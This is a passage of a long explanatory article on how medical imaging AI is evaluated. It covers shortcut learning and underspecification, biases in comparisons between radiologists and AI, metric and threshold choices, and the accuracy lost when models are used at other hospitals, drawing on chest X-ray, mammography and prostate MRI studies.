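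A model's use of a patient's age or sex can be defended, because both change the probability of disease and doctors use them too. In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave agreed that such a clue is "not wrong per se". But the doctor does not know the model is using it, so they may count age twice, once directly and once through the model's output. Clues such as a marker's style cannot be defended this way. DeGrave thought that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was rare or nonexistent, so they probably did little direct harm.

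### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In the COVID-19 datasets, using the shortcut was the best way to get a high internal score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. Sometimes many networks fit the training data equally well and get equivalent held-out scores, though some rely on sound features and others on shortcuts. The training procedure, which the paper calls underspecified, then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

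They tested this by training the same network several times and changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights. In one experiment, ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina had similar AUROCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUROCs varied significantly more (one-sided p = 0.007). In a detailed comparison of two of the networks, their predicted risks matched the true disease rates about equally well for the familiar cameras but diverged markedly for the new one.

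The same experiment on ten networks for skin conditions gave weaker results. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Their clearest example of a varying shortcut comes from networks that judged how similar two sentences were. These networks performed almost equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between their outputs and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

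If a hospital's test shows that a model is free of a particular shortcut, the result applies only to that trained model. A manufacturer could retrain it on the same data and release a version that relies on the shortcut but gets the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover. These include scoring subgroups separately, testing on images from a new source, and altering one feature of an image to see whether the output changes.

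### Attempts to remove shortcuts

Deleting a known cue can fail to fix the problem if the network has others. DeGrave and colleagues retrained their networks on images cropped to the central 75%, which removed the text markers, but performance at the other site did not improve. They suspect that the networks switched to other differences, such as the position of the shoulder blades or the brightness of the image.

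The group built a third dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. Although this dataset had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, networks trained on it scored 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 for those trained on Dataset II (p = 0.016). The networks trained on the third dataset also had similar internal and external scores. Maps of which pixels mattered most still showed some attention to shortcuts, so the improvement was only partial.

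Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate positive images from negative ones. These features could separate them in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

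When the data cannot be improved, developers can correct the network's outputs. Kina and Petersen argue that a network trained in the ordinary way learns a separate starting probability for each group. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of patients without one have a pneumothorax. An image whose lungs give no evidence either way will then score about 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. To put both groups on the same footing, the correction multiplies the odds of disease by (1 − π) / π, where π is the disease rate in the group:

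- With a drain, the odds are 3, and 3 × (0.25 / 0.75) = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.
- Without a drain, the odds are 1/3, and 1/3 × (0.75 / 0.25) = 1, which is also a probability of 0.5.

The researchers used tuning images to estimate a separate correction for each group. The AUROC rose from 0.226 to 0.73 on cases where the drain was misleading, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases where it was helpful. The network had therefore learned something about pneumothorax itself, but its reliance on drains had obscured this. Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data, an older remedy, left a wide gap between the groups, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.45.

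The test set had only 100 images, and the method works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain. Software could do this, but its accuracy is uncertain in patients without pneumothorax, where it matters. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a drain detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy, but the collection used to test it has drain labels only for patients with pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images of patients without pneumothorax that a similar detector had labelled, and found that it had missed a drain in three.

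Another approach is to train on edited images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion on data in which the direction of the X-ray beam was correlated with the disease to varying degrees. The researchers then used an image generator to make a copy of each X-ray as it would have looked from the other direction. Comparing a network's outputs on the two versions showed a reliance on beam direction that its accuracy did not reveal. Adding edited copies to the training set reduced that reliance without making the networks worse at detecting effusion. The researchers used a different generator for the final check because a network might otherwise pass by learning the quirks of the first one.

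Correcting the outputs, editing the images, and checking subgroups that a hospital has recorded all require someone to name the cue first. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks by recorded attributes miss failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. Software that groups similar cases can find some unrecorded subgroups, but it works on the network's internal features, which training tends to make insensitive to these properties.

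## Is the comparison with radiologists a fair one?

A radiologist-level claim depends as much on how well the radiologists did in the experiment as on how well the model did. Researchers choose what the radiologists see, which cases they read, who sets the reference standard and which score to compare. Each choice can widen or narrow the measured gap between the radiologists and the model without any change in the skill of either.

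### What the radiologists can see

Many reader studies, including CheXNeXt, gave radiologists only the image the model received, without the history, earlier images or side view they might have at work. This lowers the radiologists' scores and leaves the model's unchanged. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 studies that compared neural networks with doctors on medical images, and in 33 of them the doctors had no clinical information beyond the image. Louis Plesner, a Danish radiologist, says in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) that many claims of AI superiority came from studies of this kind.

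According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that access to a woman's earlier mammograms raised specificity, meaning fewer false alarms, and left sensitivity unchanged. A reader study without them therefore probably understates radiologists' specificity. Some studies provide earlier mammograms but cannot measure this benefit. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2022) compared AI with two radiologists who could use symptoms and earlier mammograms. All 392 women had cancer, so the study could not count false alarms among healthy women.

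Another restriction in the CheXNeXt study was reduced image quality, which affected both the model and the radiologists. Shrinking the images probably hurt the radiologists more, because they had trained on large images and the model had trained on small ones.

Defenders of these studies reply that the missing information handicaps the model too. Plesner told Healio (2023) that tools given patient information and earlier X-rays would very likely match radiologists, though he called this "pure speculation". He said no such system existed at the time, but general-purpose models now accept text and several images at once. Oxipit, whose software Plesner had tested, quotes a passage from his study that describes the extra data as an "unfair advantage" for the radiologists.

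Whether the comparison is fair depends on the question it is meant to answer. A study of how well networks and people interpret images should give both the same pixels. A hospital deciding whether software could replace a radiologist needs to know how the software compares with a radiologist who has the patient's file.

### Which cases the researchers choose

Test images often come from the same source as the model's training images, while the radiologists work elsewhere. In the CheXNet study, the model had adapted to the NIH's machines, patients and labelling habits, but the Stanford radiologists had not. Using images from a hospital new to both would remove this advantage, but few studies do so. Of the 82 studies included in the systematic review *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), only 25 tested the model on outside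 data, and only 14 of those compared it with professionals on the same outside cases.

Researchers also add diseased cases to test sets, as the CheXNeXt group did. In the studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, disease was present in a median of 44% of test cases, whereas breast screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women. The higher prevalence inflates PPV and F1 for both the model and the radiologists.

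How researchers pick the extra cases can matter more. In *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, seven radiologists read 122 mammograms, 90 of which showed a cancer that had gone undetected at the time. Those cases suited the study's purpose of measuring how much software helped the readers. Using them to compare the readers with the software would be unfair to the readers, because the researchers selected the cases for human error and not for machine error.

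A fixed list of findings usually favours the model, which trained on that same list. A radiologist gets no credit for noticing a broken rib that is not on the list. Plesner adds that most studies test for a single disease, which is much easier than reading the X-ray of a patient who has several.

### Reading in an experiment and reading at work

Radiologists may read differently when they know they are in an experiment. No patient suffers if they are wrong, and they may guess that the set contains far more disease than usual. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms, including some that each had previously read in the clinic, and compared their answers with the original clinical decisions on the same images. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance varied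 less there (p < 0.01). If this holds generally, reader studies understate radiologists' performance, and a model that matches them in an experiment would do worse than they do in the clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers in Australia each re-read 200 examinations that they had reported in the clinic. In contrast to the 2008 study, their overall scores tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, although the differences in sensitivity and specificity were not significant. Agreement between test and clinic (1 is perfect) was 0.72 to 0.73 when the readers had earlier images and 0.69 when they did not. Other readers who took an identical test twice reached 0.77, so 0.72 to 0.73 is close to the practical maximum. Soh and colleagues suggest that the radiologists in the 2008 study did better in the clinic partly because they had computer-aided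 detection there and not in the laboratory.

But the Australian design probably inflated the test scores. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers they had caught and ten they had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Screening readers normally catch well over half of the cancers that screening finds, so they would probably have scored higher on a second reading even under identical conditions.

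Where radiologists read a test set seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* reports no significant difference between Australian radiologists' results on test sets read at workshops and at their workplaces. Both groups knew that they were taking a test, so this does not rule out a laboratory effect, in which radiologists read differently in a test than in clinical practice. The size of any such effect, and perhaps its direction, is uncertain.

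### Who sets the right answers

A reference standard set by a panel of radiologists can bias the result for or against the model. It penalises a model for detecting something radiologists generally miss. But a model trained on the labels of many radiologists may learn something close to their average opinion, and a panel's majority vote is also a kind of average. Such a model could agree with the panel more often than an individual radiologist does without being better at detecting the disease.

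Biopsy and follow-up reduce this problem, but radiologists still influence which cancers are found. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first of the two radiologists who read each examination in a Danish region. It covered 249,402 screenings with two years of follow-up, so it had no enrichment and no laboratory effect. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the first readers' average sensitivity.

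| Cancers | Total | Found by first readers | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening | about 1,476 | 1,252 (85%) | 1,166 (79%) |
| Diagnosed later, after a normal screening result | about 557 | 39 (7%) | 126 (23%) |
| All | 2,033 | 1,291 (64%) | 1,292 (64%) |

The first group consists of cancers that the screening radiologists caught between them, so a study that counted only this group would have made the AI look clearly worse than the radiologists. The second group consists of cancers that the screening team let through, so counting only those would have made the AI look clearly better. The 39 in the second group are cases that the first reader flagged and the team then overruled. The AI's specificity was slightly lower than the first readers', at 97.5% against 97.7%.

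### The average radiologist as the bar

Radiologists differ so much that "the average radiologist" can be a low standard. In a study of 123 radiologists who read 35,895 mammograms of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer, sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79% (summarised in OBG Management, 2008). Some of that range must be due to chance, since each radiologist read only about 290 mammograms on average. Nagendran and colleagues warn that including non-experts in the comparison group can lower the human average and make the model look better.

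Averaging can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose that two radiologists and a model are equally skilled, so that all three lie on the same curve of sensitivity against specificity:

- One radiologist rarely calls a case positive and has 59% sensitivity and 95% specificity.
- The other calls more cases positive and has 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity.
- Their average is 72% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity.
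- The curve bulges outwards, so at 87.5% specificity the model's sensitivity is about 77%.

The model seems to beat the average of the two radiologists by five percentage points, although it is no better than either one. Comparing the model with each radiologist separately avoids this error.

### A metric or threshold chosen afterwards

The F1 score weights a missed case and a false alarm equally, which few clinics would do. In an invented example, a radiologist and a model read 1,000 X-rays from an emergency department, and 100 of the patients have a pneumothorax.

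| | Radiologist | Model at its best threshold for F1 | Model at the threshold the clinic needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces found | 95 | 70 | 95 |
| Pneumothoraces missed | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms among 900 other patients | 180 | 45 | 360 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| F1 score | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

A paper could truthfully report that the model beat the radiologist on F1, 0.65 to 0.51. But at the threshold that gives the model this score, it misses six times as many pneumothoraces as the radiologist. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the clinic requires at least 95% sensitivity. At a threshold that meets this requirement, the model raises twice as many false alarms as the radiologist.

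The ranking on F1 also depends on how many patients with the disease the researchers include in the test set. If half of the 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the same radiologist would score 0.88 and the model would score 0.80 at the threshold in the middle column.

### What systematic reviews found

Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of their 81 studies as having a high risk of bias, most often because of problems in the analysis. Common faults included too few patients and no allowance for overfitting. The median study compared the model with four experts. Only nine studies were prospective, and six of those took place in a working clinic. Even so, 61 abstracts stated that AI was at least comparable to doctors, and none of the 23 that claimed superiority mentioned a need for prospective trials. The count of 58 is a rough guide, because the rating tool was designed for older kinds of prediction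 model and requires some judgement.

The 2019 review pooled the 14 studies that had tested models and health professionals on the same external cases. Sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificity was 92.5% for the models and 90.5% for the professionals. These results support the view that the two performed about equally well, but the reviewers took the most accurate result from each study, which probably raised the figures for both. The professionals' specificity could also have been anywhere from 81% to 96%.

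Reviews from 2025 and 2026 show uneven progress. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* covers 56 cancer studies, 40 of which compared the model only with clinicians. The average was 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* found only four studies that compared models with clinicians in diagnosing this condition, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. They included 13 clinicians in total. The models' sensitivity was 93% and the clinicians' was 79%, with similar specificity. The 95% interval for the clinicians' AUROC was almost uninformative, running from 0.18 to 1.00.

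Old studies also remain influential. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* concludes from six studies, including CheXNet, that AI was generally comparable or superior to clinicians in controlled settings. *Transforming Breast Imaging* summarises a meta-analysis by Yoon and colleagues in which AI matched or outperformed radiologists on mammograms, particularly in reader studies. This pattern would appear if reader studies understate radiologists' performance, but a difference in the cases could also produce it.

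### Larger and fairer comparisons

Some studies fix several of these problems. In *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues pooled nine earlier reader studies with 101 radiologists and 2,652 examinations. The AI system's AUROC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.003 to 0.055. The researchers had set the largest acceptable shortfall at 0.05, a step missing from the CheXNeXt study. The result therefore supports a claim that the system was no worse than the average radiologist, although about four in ten of the radiologists outscored it.

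Britain's NHS breast screening programme regularly tests its readers with PERFORMS, a set of 60 difficult cases. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) compares Lunit's software with 552 readers, 68% of those in the programme, on two of these sets. The AI had 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity, and the readers averaged 90% and 76%. The close match probably reflects the choice of threshold. The developer recommended a score of 10.38 for recalling a woman, but the researchers also tried thresholds of about 3, chosen to match the readers. One cancer counted as found at a threshold of 2.91 and as missed at 3.06.

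*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 600 cases and 1,258 readers. Biopsy or three years of normal follow-up set the reference standard, and the readers worked in their usual clinical environment. At the developer's threshold of 10, there was no real difference in sensitivity between the AI (88.7%) and the average reader (87.5%), but the AI's specificity was significantly higher, at 87.4% against 79.2%. This is stronger evidence than a result at a matched threshold, because the developer had recommended the threshold beforehand. The threshold that matched the readers' sensitivity was 3.06 on the earlier study's 120 cases but 10.5 on these 600, so a hospital that adopted the first could have recalled many more women than it expected.

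Taib and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.942 for the AI and 0.878 for the readers, but these are not quite comparable because the AI scored each breast from 0 to 100 and the readers used a five-point scale. A coarse scale produces more ties between diseased and healthy cases, which tends to lower the AUROC. If the researchers had reduced both sets of scores to a yes or no at their recall thresholds, the AUROCs would have been about 0.88 for the AI and 0.83 for the readers, a smaller gap but still in the AI's favour.

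Scoring by whole breast could also have inflated the AI's results, since a system might recall the cancerous breast because of a harmless spot. When Taib and colleagues required the readers and the AI to mark the cancer itself, the AI's AUROC fell to 0.929 and the readers' fell further, to 0.851.

The remaining weaknesses mostly favour the AI. The readers could not see earlier mammograms, and Taib and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the set was enriched may have led the readers to recall more cases. The readers wrongly recalled 21% of the cancer-free breasts, while the Danish first readers wrongly flagged only about 2% of cancer-free screenings. The difficulty of the cases must explain much of that difference, since the AI also recalled 13% of the cancer-free breasts. Lunit funded the study but, according to Taib and colleagues, had no part in producing it. According to RSNA, Yan Chen,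 who led the 2023 comparison, plans to investigate whether small, difficult sets like these are as useful for testing AI as large datasets.

*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared four commercial tools with reports that 72 radiologists had written in the course of their work, rather than with readings done in a laboratory. The sample was 2,040 consecutive adults who had a chest X-ray at one of four Danish hospitals. Two specialist chest radiologists set the reference standard with access to every earlier and later image, and a third settled disagreements. The tools ran at their manufacturers' thresholds.

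The tools missed about as many findings as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. When a tool reported a pneumothorax, it was right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists. When a tool reported airspace disease (cloudy areas such as those that pneumonia causes), it was right only 40% to 50% of the time. The tools' specificity for airspace disease fell from 85% to 96% on X-rays with at most one finding to 27% to 69% on those with four or more, so a test set of simple X-rays would not have shown this drop.

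This comparison measured the radiologist's whole job, which involves more than interpreting the current image. One patient had a long-standing rounding of the lower corner of the lung. All the tools mistook it for fluid, but a radiologist with earlier images could have seen that it was old. The design may also have lowered the radiologists' measured sensitivity, because a report that leaves out an already known finding looks the same as one that misses it.

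## How much accuracy is lost at other hospitals?

In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that pneumonia networks lost accuracy when moved between the NIH and Mount Sinai. Later experiments on chest X-rays gave mixed results on the size of such losses. In two studies, models trained on Stanford's images matched or beat radiologists on NIH images. In a third, networks trained on Stanford's images did little better than guessing on X-rays from a Boston hospital.

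### Stanford-trained models on NIH images

Stanford ran a public competition on its CheXpert collection. Because teams submitted code, the organisers could run the models on hidden test images and later on other images. For *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the Stanford group ran the ten best available models out of 94, without retraining, on the 420 NIH images from the CheXNeXt study, reusing the specialist panel's labels and the radiologists' readings from that study.

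The models' average AUROC across five findings was 0.924 on Stanford's own test set and 0.897 on the NIH images. Some of that small gap is probably luck, because the group picked these models for their scores on the Stanford test.

The group then moved each model's threshold until its specificity equalled the radiologists' average on the NIH images, and compared sensitivities.

| Finding | Specificity of both | Radiologists' sensitivity | Models' sensitivity |
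|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 80.6% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| Cardiomegaly | 92.4% | 48.5% | 61.7% |
| Edema | 92.5% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 88.3% | 76.1% | 80.6% |
| Consolidation | 93.5% | 45.6% | 44.3% |

The same models also had an average AUROC of 0.851 for tuberculosis on X-rays from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the US, although they had not been trained to detect it. The group used each model's consolidation score as a proxy for tuberculosis. The Shenzhen images were either normal or showed signs of tuberculosis, so they were easier to classify than X-rays in a clinic would be.

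A year later, *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight competition models on the same 420 images. It measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a reader's yes-or-no calls and the reference standard. An MCC of 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Stanford images | NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| Models' average MCC | 0.570 | 0.578 |
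| Radiologists' average MCC | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Comparisons (out of 40) in which a model was significantly better | 6 | 16 |

The 40 comparisons cover eight models on five findings. On average across the findings, five of the eight models did significantly better than the radiologists on the NIH images, and none did significantly worse.

The result suggests that these models lost little or no accuracy in moving from Stanford images to NIH ones. The rise from 6 to 16 does not mean that they read the NIH images better. Their average barely changed, while the radiologists' average fell. Different radiologists read the two sets, and a weaker group reading the NIH images would produce the same rise.

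Comparing the models with radiologists helps separate poor generalisation from harder images. For cardiomegaly, the models' MCC fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH. The radiologists' MCC also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so the NIH images were probably harder to judge. Rajpurkar and colleagues call the two drops similar, but the models lost 0.126 and the radiologists 0.074, so perhaps 0.05 of the models' loss came from poor generalisation.

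### Seven networks on four collections

Rafferty and colleagues trained seven standard network designs on each of four public collections and tested every network on all four. All the labels came from reports. The score is the average AUROC over six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, lung cancer and no finding. The table gives the results for one design, DenseNet161, with internal test scores on the diagonal.

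| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | NIH test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

Across all seven designs, 12 of the 84 external scores were below 0.5, worse than guessing.

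The results at a fixed threshold were even worse. For each finding, Rafferty and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on tuning images from the training collection, and used the same threshold on the other collections. The CheXpert-trained DenseNet161 had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 72% on CheXpert images, but a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 24% on images from Boston.

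Some networks labeled nearly every image positive. One trained on NIH images had a sensitivity of 99.9%, a specificity of 0.1% and an F1 of 0.286 on MIMIC-CXR. A program that ignored the images and marked all six labels present every time would get the same F1. Each MIMIC-CXR image in the experiment counted under one of the six labels, so the program would be right one time in six. Its PPV would be 1/6 and its sensitivity 1, giving an F1 of 2 × (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.286.

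A network can also rank cases almost as well at another hospital but perform much worse at a fixed threshold. A ResNet101 trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.913 on NIH images and 0.895 on PadChest, but its specificity at the fixed threshold fell from 84% to 9%. *CheXpedition* could not have detected this kind of failure, because the researchers reset every threshold using the NIH images themselves. A hospital can only do that if it has its own labelled cases.

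### Why the two sets of results conflict

The difference between Stanford and Boston does not explain the fall to 0.561, because another study found a much smaller drop between the two. In *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mashhaditafreshi, Tariq and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network, DenseNet121, on Stanford's CheXpert and tested it on Boston's MIMIC-CXR, also using report-derived labels for both datasets.

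| Finding | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.853 | 0.735 |
| Edema | 0.852 | 0.808 |
| Consolidation | 0.714 | 0.706 |
| Atelectasis | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.864 | 0.854 |
| Average | 0.799 | 0.761 |

Harder findings don't explain the difference either. The two experiments share only two labels, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. If the DenseNet161 had matched the scores above on those two, its scores on the other four would have had to average 0.44 for its overall mean to be 0.561.

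The remaining difference is how the networks were built. Rafferty and colleagues kept only images taken from back to front and discarded many images of the common classes, so they trained on about 11,300 CheXpert images. Mashhaditafreshi and colleagues trained on 161,035, after evening out the contrast. Evening out the contrast could matter a good deal, since the public collections differ in how their makers shrank the images and adjusted the contrast.

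The variation between network designs also suggests that training is a cause of the lost accuracy. Two similar networks trained on CheXpert, a ResNet101 and a ResNeXt101, scored 0.816 and 0.831 on CheXpert itself, but 0.880 and 0.543 on PadChest. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that the pairing of training and test datasets mattered more than the choice of network, but for this pairing the choice of network determined whether the model worked. D'Amour and colleagues would predict this, since networks with equal internal scores can rely on different features. However, a mismatch in image processing that harmed some designs more than others would produce the same pattern.

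PadChest scores are also shaky because the experiment had only 48 PadChest images labelled as pneumothorax, and a tenth of the images went into the test set. About five images therefore determined a sixth of each average.

The very low scores are good evidence that a network trained with a standard recipe can score respectably on internal test data and still be useless at other hospitals, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a carefully built model loses there.

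### When the labels change and the model does not

Part of a measured fall can come from the test labels. Suppose that a model has an AUROC of *A* against what the images really show. At a given hospital, a share *a* of the images labelled positive do not show the finding, and a share *b* of those labelled negative do. Take one image labelled positive and one labelled negative, both at random:

- Both labels are right with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and the model then ranks the pair as the labels require with probability *A*.
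- Both labels are wrong with probability *ab*, and the model then ranks the pair as the labels require with probability 1 − *A*.
- Otherwise both images show the finding or neither does, and the ranking is a coin toss.

If the label errors have nothing to do with how the image looks, adding these up gives:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

In an invented example, one model works equally well at two hospitals.

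| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against what the images show | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive labels that are wrong (*a*) | 5% | 30% |
| Negative labels that are wrong (*b*) | 2% | 10% |
| AUROC against the labels | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.87 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.74 |

A paper would report a loss of 0.13 even though the model caused none of it. An error rate of 30% among positive labels is not extreme, since Oakden-Rayner's audit of the NIH labels found that rate for cardiomegaly under his more lenient rule.

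The formula also limits how much of the drop random label errors can explain. A DenseNet161 trained in Boston scored 0.879 against the Boston labels. Even a perfect model could not reach that score unless 1 − *a* − *b* were at least 0.758. If random label errors were the only problem, a CheXpert-trained network with a true score of 0.848 should have scored at least 0.5 + 0.348 × 0.758 = 0.76 in Boston. This estimate is rough, because the scores are averages over six labels and the Boston network may have learned some of the label errors, but the measured score was much lower, at 0.56.

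The effect of systematic differences in what labels mean is harder to bound. When Mashhaditafreshi and colleagues trained a network on NIH images, its average AUROC fell from 0.852 at the NIH to 0.698 in Boston, about four times the loss of the CheXpert-trained network. The labelling software is an obvious possible cause. The same Stanford program labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, while the NIH used its own, which discards uncertain mentions. For atelectasis, edema and effusion, they counted uncertain mentions in the Boston reports as positive, so "possible effusion" was labelled negative in training and positive in testing.

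Differences in how uncertain mentions were handled cannot be the main cause of the lost accuracy. For cardiomegaly and consolidation, the group counted these mentions as negative, as the NIH did, yet those two findings lost the most (0.231 and 0.183). The other three lost between 0.081 and 0.148.

The problem may be different for cardiomegaly. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged when it is at least half as wide as the chest. A radiologist reviewed a few Boston images that the networks had got wrong and judged all of them borderline by this measure. When the ratio is 0.49 or 0.51, the label depends on local habit as much as on the image. Mashhaditafreshi and colleagues also noticed that the networks associated pacemakers with an enlarged heart, so a shortcut may have contributed to the errors.

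In *CheXternal*, panels of radiologists labeled the images in both test sets. The labels therefore meant nearly the same thing in both places, which removes one source of apparent accuracy loss.

### The usual size of the loss

Systematic reviews give a better idea of the typical case than any single experiment. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies published between 2015 and April 2021 that tested a network on outside images. The studies covered 86 algorithms, nearly half of them for the chest. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms* gives the full distribution of results, converted here from percentages to counts.

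| Change in AUROC from internal to external test | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

The median loss was just under 0.05. Many external test sets were small, so some of the spread must be due to chance. But chance would produce large gains about as often as large losses, and 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05 while four gained that much.

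A loss of 0.05 matters for a radiologist-level claim because it can be about as large as the algorithm's claimed lead over radiologists, which was 0.053 for CheXNeXt on atelectasis. Whether an algorithm would keep that lead at another hospital also depends on how well radiologists read the new images, and the review did not compare the algorithms with radiologists.

Improvements in external validation also need careful interpretation. According to *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* in Radiology Business, the algorithm that improved most was externally tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very clear examples.

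Yu and colleagues found no study feature that predicted how much accuracy was lost, including the number of training images and the number of hospitals that supplied them. This is surprising, but with 86 very different algorithms, the review could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Newer reviews do not always allow the same calculation. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* covers 13 studies published from 2017 to 2025 on a three-dimensional form of mammography. Six report internal results and eight report external ones, but only one reports both, so comparing the internal results with the external ones would mostly compare different algorithms.

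### Prostate MRI and fractures in 2026

In the largest recent test, researchers led by Radboud University Medical Center evaluated PI-CAI-2B, a system that reads MRI scans to detect prostate cancers serious enough to need attention. They trained it on 18,371 examinations from 26 cities in 14 countries and tested it on patients from three trials in 20 other cities, according to the protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025). *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in October.

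| Trial | Setting | Patients | AUROC | Agreement with the standard diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Diagnosis, 18 cities | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% |
| STHLM3-MRI | Screening, Stockholm | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | Screening, London area | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% |

The main measure was agreement because an accuracy test would have had to exclude many patients. Doctors seldom take a biopsy after a clear scan, so between a third and two thirds of the patients in each trial had no biopsy or follow-up to confirm the diagnosis. The researchers tested whether the system agreed with the standard diagnosis as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of five percentage points set in advance. The system met this criterion in all three trials.

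For patients without a biopsy, the standard diagnosis was the opinion of at least two expert radiologists, which has the usual drawbacks of a panel. Hall's figures for the average radiologist, 67.4% agreement in PRIME and 72.8% in the London trial, are also indirect. Under the protocol, they are estimates from an earlier study in which 62 radiologists read 400 Dutch and Norwegian scans. The system's 15-point lead is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison on the same patients would be. Saha and colleagues conclude only that the system was comparable to standard readings.

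The system's threshold held up less well at other hospitals than its ranking of cases. At one fixed threshold, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in Stockholm but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found a similar number of cancers at the same threshold, with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Some of this difference may come from the radiologists, since a system looks more sensitive and less specific when compared with a team that recommends few biopsies.

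Accuracy varied a good deal between hospitals. Yusuf Yeşil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, reports in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026) that the AUROC was below 0.80 at 28% of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32%. Much of this variation could be chance, because PRIME had only about 26 patients per city. If a third of them had cancer, the standard error of each city's AUROC would be about 0.09. A system with a true AUROC of 0.86 in every city would then score below 0.80 in about a quarter of cities and above 0.90 in about a third.

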